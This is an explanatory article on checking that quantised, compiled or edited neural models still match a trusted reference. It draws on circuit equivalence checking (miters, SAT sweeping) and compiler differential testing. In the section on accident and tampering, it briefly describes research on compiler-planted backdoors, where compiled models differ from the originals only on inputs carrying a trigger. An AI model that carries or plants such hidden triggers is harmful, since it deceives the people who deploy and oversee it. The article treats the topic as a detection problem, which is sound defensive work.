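# Checking that a modified neural model matches a trusted reference except where changes were declared

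## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Engineers rarely run a neural network in exactly the form they trained and tested. Before release they shrink it to fit a phone, translate it for another chip, or adjust it so that some of its answers change. Equivalence checking means showing that the altered network still behaves like the original, except where someone declared a change. The original is called the *reference model*, or f, and the altered version is the *modified copy*, or g. Many of the methods come from circuit designers and compiler writers, who faced the same problem long before neural networks became common.

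A converted model can be almost as accurate as the original and still give different answers. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted ResNet 50, a widely used image classifier, with LiteRT, a standard tool for running models on phones. The conversion stored the model's numbers as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit decimals. Accuracy on 7,854 test images fell by 0.42 percentage points, a loss many teams would accept, but the copy's answer differed from the original's on 2.42% of the images. For one photograph, the original's top answer was golden retriever (probability 0.14, against 0.12 for cocker spaniel), and the copy's was cocker spaniel. A copy made with a second tool, ONNX Runtime, lost only 0.15 points of accuracy but changed 4.07% of the answers, so it would look like the better copy if judged by accuracy alone. Rane ran the phone software on desktop processors,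 so the rates on a phone may differ, but reruns of the original gave bit-identical outputs, which rules out measurement noise.

### Networks as functions

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) builds it from nodes that each perform one small operation. A very small network might multiply its input by 2.3, add 1, and apply the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. That network is f(x) = max(0, 2.3x + 1). The constants set during training are the network's *weights*, and the values its nodes produce are its *activations*. Practical networks arrange very many such nodes in *layers*, each of which takes the previous layer's activations as input.

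Suppose someone compresses this network by rounding 2.3 to 2, which gives g(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). At x = 10, the original network outputs 24 and the compressed one outputs 21. But both output 1 at x = 0 and 0 for every x below −0.5, so a tester who tried only those inputs would see no difference.

A classifier has one output for each possible label. Its last step, called softmax, turns the raw scores (*logits*) into probabilities that add up to 1, and the answer is the label with the highest probability. A language model works in a similar way, except that its input is text and its outputs are probabilities for the next *token*, a word or a piece of a word. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product over its tokens:

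p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Software generates text by picking a token, appending it to the input and running the model again. One changed token alters the input to every later step, so two models whose outputs differ slightly at one position can produce quite different passages.

### What people do to a trained model

Six modifications come up most often, and they differ in how much of the old behaviour should survive.

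| Modification | What happens to the model | Should behaviour stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Recompiling | A compiler rewrites the same computation for another chip or program | Yes, everywhere |
| Quantising | Weights, and often activations, move to fewer bits | Yes, apart from small numerical differences |
| Pruning | Weights or whole layers disappear | Yes, approximately |
| Fine-tuning | Training continues on new examples | It should change on the new task; elsewhere it should usually stay, though developers seldom say so |
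| Editing one fact | A small change to the weights replaces one stored association | It should change for that fact and what follows from it, and nowhere else |
| Removing a capability | Further training or editing makes the model fail on one subject | It should change on that subject, and nowhere else |

A *declared change* is a difference that the copy is allowed or required to have. The *declared region*, D, is the set of inputs where it applies. For the first three rows of the table, D is normally empty, though quantising and pruning need some numerical tolerance. Any disagreement between f and g on an input outside D is an *undeclared difference*. The task is to find such differences or prove that there are none.

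A modification's label does not always describe its effect accurately. Recompiling preserved every decision of the original in all 34 of Rane's conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic. But TensorRT, Nvidia's converter, allows a less precise number format by default, and a nominally 32-bit conversion with those defaults changed nine decisions of a small image model. Rounding can also change decisions when developers merge an adapter, a small add-on often produced by fine-tuning, into a model's main weights. The merge is plain addition and would change nothing in exact arithmetic. *Chinese Decision* (2026), which describes a family of language models that choose among fixed options, reports that rounding during the merge changed 0.45 to 0.68% of the models' top answers, more than half the 0.81 to 1.08% that 8-bit quantising changed.

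### Why equal accuracy does not show equal behaviour

Suppose two models each answer 950 of 1,000 test items correctly. If they make the same 50 mistakes, they agree on every item. If their mistakes fall on different items, one model is right and the other wrong on 100 items, yet both still score 95%. More generally, Rababah and colleagues prove that when two models share an accuracy α, the proportion of items that both get right can be anywhere from 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to α. This range is 90 to 95% when accuracy is 95%, but 20 to 60% when accuracy is 60%, so the accuracy of weak models puts little limit on how many items both get right.

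Real models fall between the best and worst cases, and not near the best. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed language model and its original on one task. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 the compressed model got a different set of items right. Across the whole collection, the median accuracy difference was 2.2 points, while the median share of items that switched between right and wrong was 12%. Much of the collection consists of volunteers' compressions of 2023 models. In newer releases from a professional vendor, about a third as many items switched, but the ratio of switched items to accuracy difference was almost the same.

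*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls these switches *flips* and attributes the near-balance of gains and losses to the *margin*, the gap between the probabilities of the best and second-best answers. Models tend to have wide margins where they are right and narrow ones where they are wrong. Quantising the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its correct answers on a general-knowledge test and 13.2% of its incorrect ones. The model has fewer wrong answers than right ones, but the wrong ones change more often, and enough of them become right to offset the correct answers it loses. The paper's count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise it by 20 to 40% on multiple-choice tests. A comparison with a reference has to include these changes, because g has departed from f whether or not either is right.

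Test-set results are also weak evidence about inputs unlike those in the set. In *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) quantised a classifier of wildlife photographs and measured no change in accuracy, although the original and quantised versions disagreed on 326 of 8,154 images. They also tested a small digit recogniser, whose original and 8-bit versions disagreed on 14 of 10,000 ordinary test images and on 542 of the same images after they added artificial fog.

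The same cancellation affects other averages. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that quantising flipped between 13 and 21% of responses on three datasets, even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. Published claims of negligible loss still tend to rest on averages like this. Singh audited 16 such claims and found none that had set a maximum acceptable difference in advance.

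### Accident and tampering

Most differences are unintended effects of rounding, and these occur mainly where the margin is small. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), an early study of pruning, found that the images most sensitive to pruning were also hard for the uncompressed model. Its accuracy on them was 39.81%, compared with 76.75% on the full ImageNet test. Rane used this pattern to select, before any conversion, the 200 images with the smallest margins under the original model. Those images were enough to detect all 40 image-model conversions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions.

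Software faults are accidents too, but they need not follow that pattern. In 2025 a compiler bug affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model, for almost two weeks, even though the company had "strict equivalence standards" for the different kinds of chip it uses (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025).

Deliberate tampering is a harder problem, because the attacker chooses where the difference goes. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) built models whose compiled copies matched the originals on all ordinary test inputs and differed only on inputs that carried a chosen trigger. There is no reason to expect a planted difference like this to appear on small-margin images, which are a sensible place to look for rounding damage.

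### What the checker can see

The more access the model's owner gives, the more thorough a check can be. With access to *outputs only*, the checker sends inputs and receives labels or text. Access to *output probabilities* adds the number attached to each candidate answer. A checker with the *weights* has the entire function and can compute everything else from it. Each level is strictly stronger than the one before, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Papers use the colour names for these levels inconsistently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls access to output probabilities "grey-box" and reserves "white-box" for full access to weights and activations, while *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) calls access to raw scores alone "white-box".

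A model's class probabilities can change substantially even when its labels barely change. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) kept the weights and text of 180 classifiers fixed and varied only the running conditions, such as numerical precision and the number of texts processed together. Some settings changed almost no labels but moved class probabilities by tens of percentage points. There is also a rough numerical relationship between the two kinds of evidence. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 language models using *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. The share of positions at which the top token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05.

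Outsiders often get only the weakest level of access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties can often only send queries to the most advanced commercial models, at the developer's discretion. External evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Proof methods need the weights of both f and g, so for closed models, mostly only the developer can use them.

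### Testing and proof

Testing means running f and g on chosen inputs and comparing the results. A single disagreement on an input outside D shows that the models fail the check. That input is a *counterexample*, and anyone who has both models can run it again. Finding no disagreement is much weaker evidence, because the models may still differ on untested inputs. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, and no test set covers a noticeable fraction of them.

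A proof covers every input in a set. A *verifier* is a program that searches for such a proof. It is *sound* if it never reports agreement where a difference exists, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always reaches the right answer.

The two toy functions from earlier show how a verifier can be sound but not complete. For x between 0 and 1, the outputs of f and g differ by 0.3x, so the gap never exceeds 0.3. A crude verifier checking that the gap stays below 0.5 might compute only the range of each function, which is 1 to 3.3 for f and 1 to 3 for g. Those ranges allow a gap of up to 2.3, so it returns "unknown". It is sound because it certified nothing false, but it is not complete because it failed to confirm a true bound. Albarghouthi divides the field the same way, into complete methods, which turn the network into a system of constraints and solve it, and approximate methods, which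 push a whole set of inputs through the layers at once.

### What a trusted reference provides

Verification normally starts from a specification of correct behaviour, and for most neural networks nobody can write one. Albarghouthi observes that there is no mathematical definition of recognising a cat in a picture, which is why people train networks to do it. With a trusted reference f, nobody has to write a specification, because f's outputs serve as one. The modified model g has to match them under one of several formal definitions of matching. Circuit designers also check one design against another, by joining the two in a *miter*, a circuit that outputs 1 exactly when they disagree. Albarghouthi thinks two networks are unlikely to agree on every possible input in practice, and that this is not worth demanding for images, since most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise. Practical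 checks cover only a set of inputs that somebody cares about.

A copy that matches the reference also reproduces its faults. If f mislabels a stop sign in the rain, a perfect copy mislabels it too, and the check passes. A hidden trigger in f carries over in the same way. The check also counts undeclared improvements as failures. Rane's ONNX Runtime copy of ResNet 50 corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones, and all 216 are undeclared differences from the reference. Trust in f has to come from its own earlier validation, and a developer who wants some of its errors repaired in the copy has to declare those repairs as changes.

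## How circuit designers prove two designs equal

Chip designers have compared modified copies with trusted references for decades. An engineer describes what a circuit should compute, and software rewrites that description repeatedly to make the chip smaller or faster. Before manufacture, engineers check that the rewritten version still produces the same outputs as the trusted description, called the *golden* design. *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping* (Biere, Fazekas and colleagues, 2024) describes this check as one of the oldest and most successful industrial uses of formal proof. The declared region D is normally empty, so the proof must cover every input. The main exception is an engineering change order, which deliberately alters a finished design.

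### Building the miter

Take a reference circuit that computes (a AND b) OR (a AND c), where a, b and c are each 0 or 1. An optimiser replaces it with a AND (b OR c), which saves a gate. The miter feeds the same a, b and c to both circuits and joins their outputs with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ:

m = [(a AND b) OR (a AND c)] XOR [a AND (b OR c)]

If a is 0, both circuits output 0. If a is 1, both output b OR c. The XOR gate therefore always receives two equal values, and m can never be 1. When circuits have several outputs, the miter has one XOR gate for each pair of outputs and an OR gate that combines them, so m is 1 if any pair differs.

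An engineer could check a circuit with three inputs by trying all eight combinations. But each extra input doubles the number of combinations, so a circuit that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

### What the solver's answers mean

Checkers usually hand the miter to a *SAT solver*, a program that takes a logical formula and looks for values of its variables that make it true. (SAT is short for satisfiability.) The checker first translates each gate into short conditions called *clauses*. For a gate z = x AND y, there are three:

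(NOT z OR x), (NOT z OR y), (NOT x OR NOT y OR z)

All three hold exactly when z has the value the gate would give it. The checker then adds the condition that m equals 1, so the whole formula describes an input on which the two circuits disagree. The solver searches for such an input.

If the answer is "unsatisfiable", no such input exists and the circuits are equal. If it is "satisfiable", the solver also returns a counterexample, which is an input on which the circuits differ. Suppose the optimiser had wrongly produced a AND (b XOR c). The solver would return a = b = c = 1, the only one of the eight possible inputs that exposes the fault. On that input, the reference outputs 1 and the faulty copy outputs 0. A solver can also run out of time, in which case we don't know whether the circuits are equal.

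Engineers can check either answer without trusting the solver. They can run a counterexample through both circuits and compare the outputs. For an unsatisfiable answer, many solvers can write out their deductions as a proof, which a separate, much simpler program can check.

### Sweeping from inputs to outputs

The solver often fails when given the whole miter at once. Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues tried this on 18 miters in *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking* (2006), and the solver hit its 30-minute limit on 14. Their checker solved all 18, each in under 94 seconds. It relied heavily on *SAT sweeping*, which proves that gates inside the two circuits are equal before checking the outputs.

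Sweeping starts with a fast step that needs no solver. The checker rewrites both circuits using only two-input AND gates and inverters. Each time it needs an AND gate, it looks in a table for an existing gate with the same two inputs and reuses that gate if there is one. This technique, called *structural hashing*, merges two identical circuits into one. It merges nothing in the small example above, because no two gates have the same pair of inputs.

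Next, the checker runs random inputs through both circuits and groups the gates that gave the same values every time. (It also groups gates that always gave opposite values, since an inverter makes those equal.) Suppose it happens to pick the first five inputs in this table:

| Input (a, b, c) | a AND b | a AND c | b OR c | Reference output | Copy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
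| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 (added later) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After five inputs, a AND b has matched both outputs, so the checker puts all three in one group. It then uses the solver to test pairs from the group, starting with the gates nearest the inputs. It builds a small miter for a AND b against the reference output, and the solver finds a difference at a = 1, b = 0, c = 1. The checker simulates both circuits on this counterexample (the last row of the table) and removes a AND b from the group. The two outputs still match, and the solver finds no input on which they differ, which completes the proof.

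In a large circuit, one counterexample can split many groups at once. When the solver proves two gates equal, the checker merges them, so everything downstream reads from a single gate. Some later gates then have identical inputs, and structural hashing merges them without a query. The rest still need the solver, but it has less logic to compare. The checker works from inputs to outputs so that each query benefits from earlier merges.

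Each wrong guess still takes a solver query to refute, so Mishchenko and colleagues use each counterexample to look for others. Their checker flips one input bit at a time, choosing among the bits that feed the two gates in question, and simulates each resulting *distance-1 pattern*. If a pattern separates more gates, the checker flips its bits in the same way, and it continues until no new pattern helps. On four test circuits, each a single circuit being simplified, this cut the number of queries that ended in a counterexample by 45% on average, and solver time on those queries by 35%. There is less to save in a miter of two equal circuits, because most of the solver's time goes into proofs. Mishchenko and colleagues do not know why the method works, but they suspect that gates which random inputs cannot separate tend to differ on inputs that are close together.

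### How much sweeping adds

Biere and colleagues measured how much each technique contributed on 341 circuits from a 2012 hardware verification competition and 324 from the 2020 edition. They made two miters from each circuit, one comparing it with an identical copy and the other comparing it with a version optimised by ABC, a widely used open-source circuit design tool. Their solver, Kissat, received each miter as a plain list of clauses, with no circuit diagram, and had 5,000 seconds to solve it.

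They ran Kissat with and without sweeping, and with and without *congruence closure*. Congruence closure recognises gates in the list of clauses and merges those that apply the same operation to the same inputs, so it serves the same purpose as structural hashing. The table gives the number of miters solved, with ABC's own sweeping tool for comparison.

| Miters | Neither technique | Congruence closure only | Sweeping only | Both | ABC |
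|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, identical copy (341) | 329 | 341 | 339 | 341 | 341 |
| 2012, optimised copy (341) | 330 | 329 | 334 | 336 | 335 |
| 2020, identical copy (324) | 296 | 324 | 309 | 324 | 324 |
| 2020, optimised copy (324) | 298 | 305 | 307 | 309 | 320 |

Without congruence closure or sweeping, Kissat failed to prove 28 circuits in the 2020 set equal to exact copies of themselves, even with 83 minutes for each. With congruence closure alone, it proved them all. Congruence closure helped less on the optimised copies, where equal gates often have different inputs, and by itself it did not help on the 2012 optimised set. Sweeping helped on both optimised sets. The gains look small partly because the plain solver already solved more than nine-tenths of the miters. ABC, which has access to the circuit's structure, solved 11 more of the optimised miters in the 2020 set than Kissat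 did with both techniques.

On the optimised miters, 91% of the sweeping queries in the 2012 set and 95% in the 2020 set produced an assignment that refuted the guess. Kissat then changes one variable at a time in that assignment, much as in distance-1 patterns, and keeps the changes that break no clause. This gave about 13 extra refinements per failed guess on the 2012 set and 32 on the 2020 set. Sweeping still found 446,784 equalities in the 2012 optimised miters. In another run, Kissat wrote out its proofs, and a separate program confirmed 331 of 335 for the 2012 optimised miters and all 309 for the 2020 ones.

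### Why a hard problem is often easy

Equivalence checking is *coNP-complete*. A single input on which two circuits give different outputs proves that they differ, but nobody knows how to give a similarly short proof of equality for every pair of equal circuits. A method that was fast on all circuits could also be used to quickly solve many other problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. But coNP-completeness describes the worst case, and the pairs of circuits in a design project are far from arbitrary.

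*On Structure-Aware SAT Solving* (Goldberg, 2026) explains that when two circuits have similar structure, a short proof can relate their internal points one after another. *Simulation-based Parallel Sweeping* (Liu and Young, 2025) gives a small example in which two gates depend on five inputs, so a complete comparison has to cover 32 combinations. Both gates can also be written as functions of the same three intermediate gates, and comparing those functions takes only eight combinations. If every gate in a circuit with hundreds of inputs lies a few steps from points already proved equal and merged, the total work grows roughly with the number of gates instead of doubling with every input.

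The shortcut can miss equalities because some combinations of intermediate values never occur. For instance, x OR y cannot be 0 while y AND z is 1, since the first requires y to be 0 and the second requires it to be 1. Two gates that differ only on such a combination still agree on every real input, but the local comparison fails. A successful comparison proves the gates equal, but a failed one does not prove they differ, so the shortcut by itself is sound but incomplete.

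A typical optimisation step replaces a few gates and leaves the values at most other points unchanged, so even after many steps an optimised circuit has many internal points equal to those in the original. *FORWORD* (2025) applies sweeping to whole numbers instead of single bits. When it compared circuits for AES, a standard encryption method, it merged about half of the nodes, after which proving the outputs equal was trivial. General-purpose solvers struggle to find such proofs unaided. Goldberg attributes this to their search, which rules out large blocks of possible assignments but does not follow the layout of the circuit.

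### Where arithmetic defeats it

Sweeping works least well on circuits that multiply and add. These contain long chains of XOR gates, and flipping any one input of a chain flips its output, so a solver cannot determine the output until it has fixed every input. In the worst case, the proofs these solvers build grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

In *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 50 pairs of equal arithmetic circuits from industry, allowing an hour for each pair. ABC's equivalence checker proved 25 pairs equal, a plain SAT solver proved 26, and their own tool proved 45. Their tool sweeps as usual, but for pairs of gates with a high density of XOR chains, it simulates every input combination instead of using the solver.

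Each engine can quickly handle some pairs of gates that the other cannot. In one of these circuits, the solver could not resolve a pair with 30 inputs within an hour, while simulation took 13 seconds. The solver proved another pair, with 96 inputs, in under a hundredth of a second, but simulation timed out. Exhaustive simulation becomes impractical not far beyond 30 inputs, since it takes up to 4 minutes for 32 inputs and about half a day for 40.

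Liu and Young ran exhaustive simulation on a graphics processor and tested it on nine very large miters, which they made by duplicating standard circuits many times. Their tool proved four of them without a SAT solver. ABC had run on one of these four, a logarithm circuit, for 122 days without finishing, and the new tool finished in 1.4 days. The method suits this circuit well because each output depends on at most 32 inputs. A commercial checker took about as long as the new tool, so ABC's 122 days are a poor guide to the state of the art. On a square-root circuit with 128 inputs per copy, simulation removed only 0.7% of the miter, and ABC then took as long on the rest as it would have on the whole miter.

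Better search will not remove every such obstacle. In *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution*, Liew (2026) studied the miter that compares (xy)z with x(yz) for n-bit numbers. Most SAT solvers build proofs by *resolution*, a rule that combines two clauses into a new one. Liew proved that for common multiplier designs, any resolution proof of this equality must have a size of at least

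2^Ω((n / log n)^(1/4))

where Ω hides a constant factor. This grows faster than any power of n, so no improvement in the solver's search can make the proofs short. The result concerns associativity, and other identities behave differently. For xy = yx, short proofs do exist in theory, but experiments suggest that solvers do not find them. Liew also cites an evaluation on multiplier benchmarks from 2025 in which Kissat did no better than MiniSat, a solver from twenty years earlier.

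Algebraic methods get around the problem by treating a multiplier as an equation between polynomials, and they can verify large multipliers. Another approach restores the missing similarity. *ReVEAL* (2025) uses a neural network to infer which standard architecture an optimised multiplier came from, then compares the multiplier with a verified template of that architecture.

AI-written solvers have made some equivalence checks faster. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had a coding agent write a separate SAT solver for each of 189 families of formulas, at an average cost of $37. A general solver assembled from over a hundred earlier prototypes won the SAT track at the 2026 SAT Competition.

 

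The agent wrote an equivalence-checking solver for circuits from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project, and the researchers tried it on 16 new pairs. On eight of them, the solver was about 3.5 times as fast as ABC, or 2.2 times as fast when counting the time to check its answers. It rejected the other eight, which computed the sum or maximum of 32 inputs, as unsupported, whereas ABC finished all 16.

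### Circuits with memory

In the circuits described so far, each output depends only on the current inputs. Most chips also have registers, which store values from one clock cycle to the next, so an output can also depend on earlier inputs. If both designs have the same registers, the checker can treat each stored value as an extra input and each updated value as an extra output, and compare the designs without tracking values over time. Green and colleagues did this for a second set of circuits.

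If the registers differ, the checker can *unroll* the designs by chaining together one copy of the circuit per clock cycle. The 18 miters that Mishchenko and colleagues used were circuits unrolled over 3 to 80 cycles. Such a proof covers only the unrolled cycles, and the formula grows with each one. Sweeping helps here too, and *Functional Reduction to Speed Up Bounded Model Checking* (2025) applies it during the unrolling. Text generation poses a similar problem because each token feeds into the next step.

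### What the method needs

SAT sweeping needs discrete values, a fixed structure and many internal points that are exactly equal. Chips have discrete values and a fixed structure by design, and optimisers usually preserve enough of the equal points. A neural network on a computer also has discrete values, because the machine stores every number in a fixed number of bits. For a fixed input size, an engineer could in principle write the whole network as a circuit and build a miter. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels would supply 6,272 input bits, and each layer would add many multiplications and additions. Fixed weights make each multiplication simpler, but the circuit would still have to compute long sums.

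The requirement for exactly equal points is harder to meet. Recompiling may preserve some of them, although a compiler that adds the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a sum. Quantising destroys most of them. In the toy networks from the previous section, 2.3x + 1 and 2x + 1 are equal only at x = 0, so a sweeping tool cannot merge them. If the same is true throughout the network, the solver has to check the whole miter at once.

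A quantised copy also needs a looser test than exact equality, so the miter would have to output 1 only when the two results differ by more than the allowed tolerance. A proof that works through the network step by step would then need to track how far apart two internal values can be, because nearly equal values cannot be merged and small gaps can grow from one layer to the next.

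## How compiler testers find disagreements

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a chip and rewrites the program to make it faster. These rewrites can go wrong in much the same way as circuit optimisations. One version of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, simplified the condition "x = 0 or x < −3" to "x < −3", which gives a different answer only at x = 0. Researchers can prove some individual translations correct, which is called translation validation, but the developers of large compilers rely mainly on testing.

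### The oracle problem

Testing a program requires an *oracle*, which is any means of telling whether an output is correct. Someone who writes a test by hand works out the right answer in advance. But a random generator can produce millions of programs, some of them tens of thousands of lines long, and nobody knows what they should print. This is called the *oracle problem*.

*Differential testing* avoids the problem. The tester gives the same program to several compilers, or to one compiler with optimisation switched on and off, then runs the compiled programs and compares their outputs. If two outputs differ, at least one is wrong. With three or more compilers, the tester suspects whichever one disagrees with the majority.

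A compiler and the machine that runs its output together form a function from programs to printed results, so comparing two compilers is the same kind of task as comparing f and g. Comparing compilers misses any mistake they all share, but such mistakes seem to be rare. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a test program.

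### How Csmith writes a test program

Yang and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Random text would almost never compile, so Csmith follows the grammar of C. It first creates some data types and then starts writing a function. At each point it picks a kind of statement or expression at random from a table of probabilities and fills in the variables, creating new ones as needed. It discards any new fragment that fails a safety check. The finished program takes no input and ends by printing a *checksum*, a number computed from the final values of its global variables, which is all the tester has to compare.

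The safety check is the difficult part. The C standard leaves the effect of some actions undefined, such as using an invalid pointer or letting a signed integer grow too large for its storage, and a compiler may produce any result for a program that does one of them. In *CSMITHEDGE*, Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson give the example of a function that prints "Overflow!" if x times x is negative. With x = 1,000,000, the product does not fit in 32 bits and wraps around to a negative number, so the unoptimised program prints the message. An optimising compiler can delete the test on the grounds that a square is never negative, and the program then prints nothing. The standard allows both results, so the difference is not evidence of a compiler bug.

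If a generator allowed programs that depend on undefined or unspecified behaviour, false alarms would hide the real bugs. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose, for example, which argument of a function to evaluate first. Csmith avoids some of these by how it builds programs, for instance by giving every variable a starting value. For others, it analyses where each pointer could point or wraps an arithmetic operation in a check. Its division wrapper returns the first number unchanged if the second is 0.

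### What Csmith found

In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler tested, commercial ones included, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The second kind of failure, a *miscompilation*, is more dangerous because nothing warns the programmer.

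The same experiments give some evidence for the value of proof. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers have proved most of its translation steps correct. Csmith found miscompilations in CompCert too, but they came from parts the proof did not cover. After the developers extended the proof, Csmith found no miscompilations in the new version in about six years of processor time.

Csmith's success had little to do with reaching new parts of the compilers. *Coverage* is the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's own test suite raised line coverage from 75.13% to 75.58% and branch coverage from 46.26% to 47.11%. For Clang, LLVM's C compiler, the gains were 0.15 and 0.26 percentage points. Yang and colleagues call this a negative result and suspect that line and branch coverage are too shallow as measures.

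The LLVM bug at the start of this section shows how a test suite can run a faulty line without revealing the fault. Before simplifying the condition, LLVM had to check that the first constant was smaller than the second, but it compared them as unsigned numbers, which turns −3 into a huge positive number. The comparison is still correct whenever both constants have the same sign, so a test with the constants 2 and 5 would cover the line and pass. A method that uses coverage to choose its next inputs may therefore pass over an input that would expose a difference, because that input adds no coverage.

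### Equivalence modulo inputs

Another way around the oracle problem is to change a program in a way that should not affect its output. Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, do this by deleting code that did not run. Take this five-line program:

1. read n
2. total = 2 × n
3. if n > 10:
4.   total = total − 7
5. print total

On the input n = 4, the program prints 8 and never reaches line 4. The tester deletes that line and compiles the shorter program, which must also print 8 when n = 4. If it prints anything else, the compiler has a bug. The two programs differ on other inputs (for n = 20, the original prints 33 and the variant prints 40), so the tester compares them only on the input used to find the unexecuted code.

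Programs P and Q are *equivalent modulo* a set of inputs I if P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I. For a modified model, the set I would contain every input outside D.

Deleting code that does not run on a given input can expose compiler bugs, because the compiler has to translate the program for every possible input, and a small deletion can change which optimisations it applies. In one case, deleting some checks that never failed made a long function short enough for Clang to copy it into the code that called it. One optimisation then merged three one-byte values into a single four-byte read. A second treated that read as undefined, because it ran past the end of the data, and dropped the instructions that set the values.

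In eleven months, the method found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, 95 of them miscompilations. Developers had fixed 110 by the time of publication. But the results depended heavily on the starting programs, or *seeds*. Of 195 reports, 191 came from variants of Csmith programs, three from compiler test suites and one from an existing open-source project. The Csmith seeds averaged 4,590 lines, of which 1,327 never ran, so the method had plenty of code to delete. According to *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code*, a blog post from the Csmith group, random code is mostly dead unless it is very simple, and this turned out to be a hidden advantage.

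Csmith programs and the test-suite programs take no input, so only one of the 195 reports came from a program where the choice of input could have mattered. The bug count is good evidence that deleting dead code exposes compiler faults, but it provides little evidence of how well the method works when the code that runs depends on the input.

### Shrinking failures and sorting them

When compilers disagree on a program of several thousand lines, it is hard for a developer to see what went wrong. *Test-case reduction* shrinks the program automatically. The reducer deletes a piece, recompiles the rest and checks whether the compilers still disagree. If they do, it keeps the deletion; otherwise it puts the piece back. It repeats this with other pieces until it can delete nothing more. *On the Feasibility of Deduplicating Compiler Bugs with Bisection* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding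 that reduced programs average about 30 lines, though reducing a single one can take hours.

Each deletion can introduce undefined behaviour, for example by removing the line that initialises a variable. The compilers may then disagree for a legitimate reason, so the reducer has to check validity at every step. A deletion can also make the program trigger a different bug from the original, which testers call *slippage*.

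Reduction also affects which bugs researchers report. Le and colleagues found many disagreements in variants of real open-source projects but managed to reduce only one, a crash involving the compression program gzip. Csmith programs were easier to reduce with existing tools. The method may therefore seem more dependent on Csmith seeds than it is, because bugs found with those seeds were easier to report.

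Many failures also turn out to be the same bug. In one collection that Zhou and colleagues studied, 1,235 failing Csmith programs came from only 29 bugs in GCC. Crashes are fairly easy to sort, since the compiler usually prints a characteristic error message. A miscompiled program gives no such clue, so testers look for the step that caused the failure:

- Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020), in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*, skip optimisation steps until the wrong output disappears. The step that makes the difference serves as a fingerprint for the bug, although two bugs can share one.
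- Zhou and colleagues search the compiler's version history for the change that first made the program fail. A single change can introduce or expose several bugs, so they also record which optimisations the failure needs. Compared with two earlier methods, this saved an average of 34% and 11% of the human effort needed to find the same number of bugs.

Testers need to sort failures because some bugs cause far more of them than others. Livinskii and colleagues describe a typical pattern in which 1% of test programs trigger one bug, 0.01% trigger another and 0.0001% trigger a third. Until someone fixes the common bug, its failures hide those caused by the rarer bugs.

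### When a generator stops finding bugs

A test generator finds almost nothing new once developers have fixed enough of the bugs it exposes. In July 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, wrote on Twitter that LLVM had become "amazingly resistant" to Csmith. He had run a million tests overnight without finding a crash or a miscompilation, as Even-Mendoza and colleagues report.

LLVM still had bugs. Even-Mendoza and colleagues tested recent versions of GCC, LLVM and Microsoft's compiler intensively with Csmith and found no miscompilations, but they found seven after loosening Csmith's safety rules. Csmith wraps nearly every arithmetic operation in a check, which prevents some optimisations from applying. The modified tool removes unnecessary checks and accepts some risk of undefined behaviour. To save time, it looks for that behaviour only in programs on which the compilers disagree.

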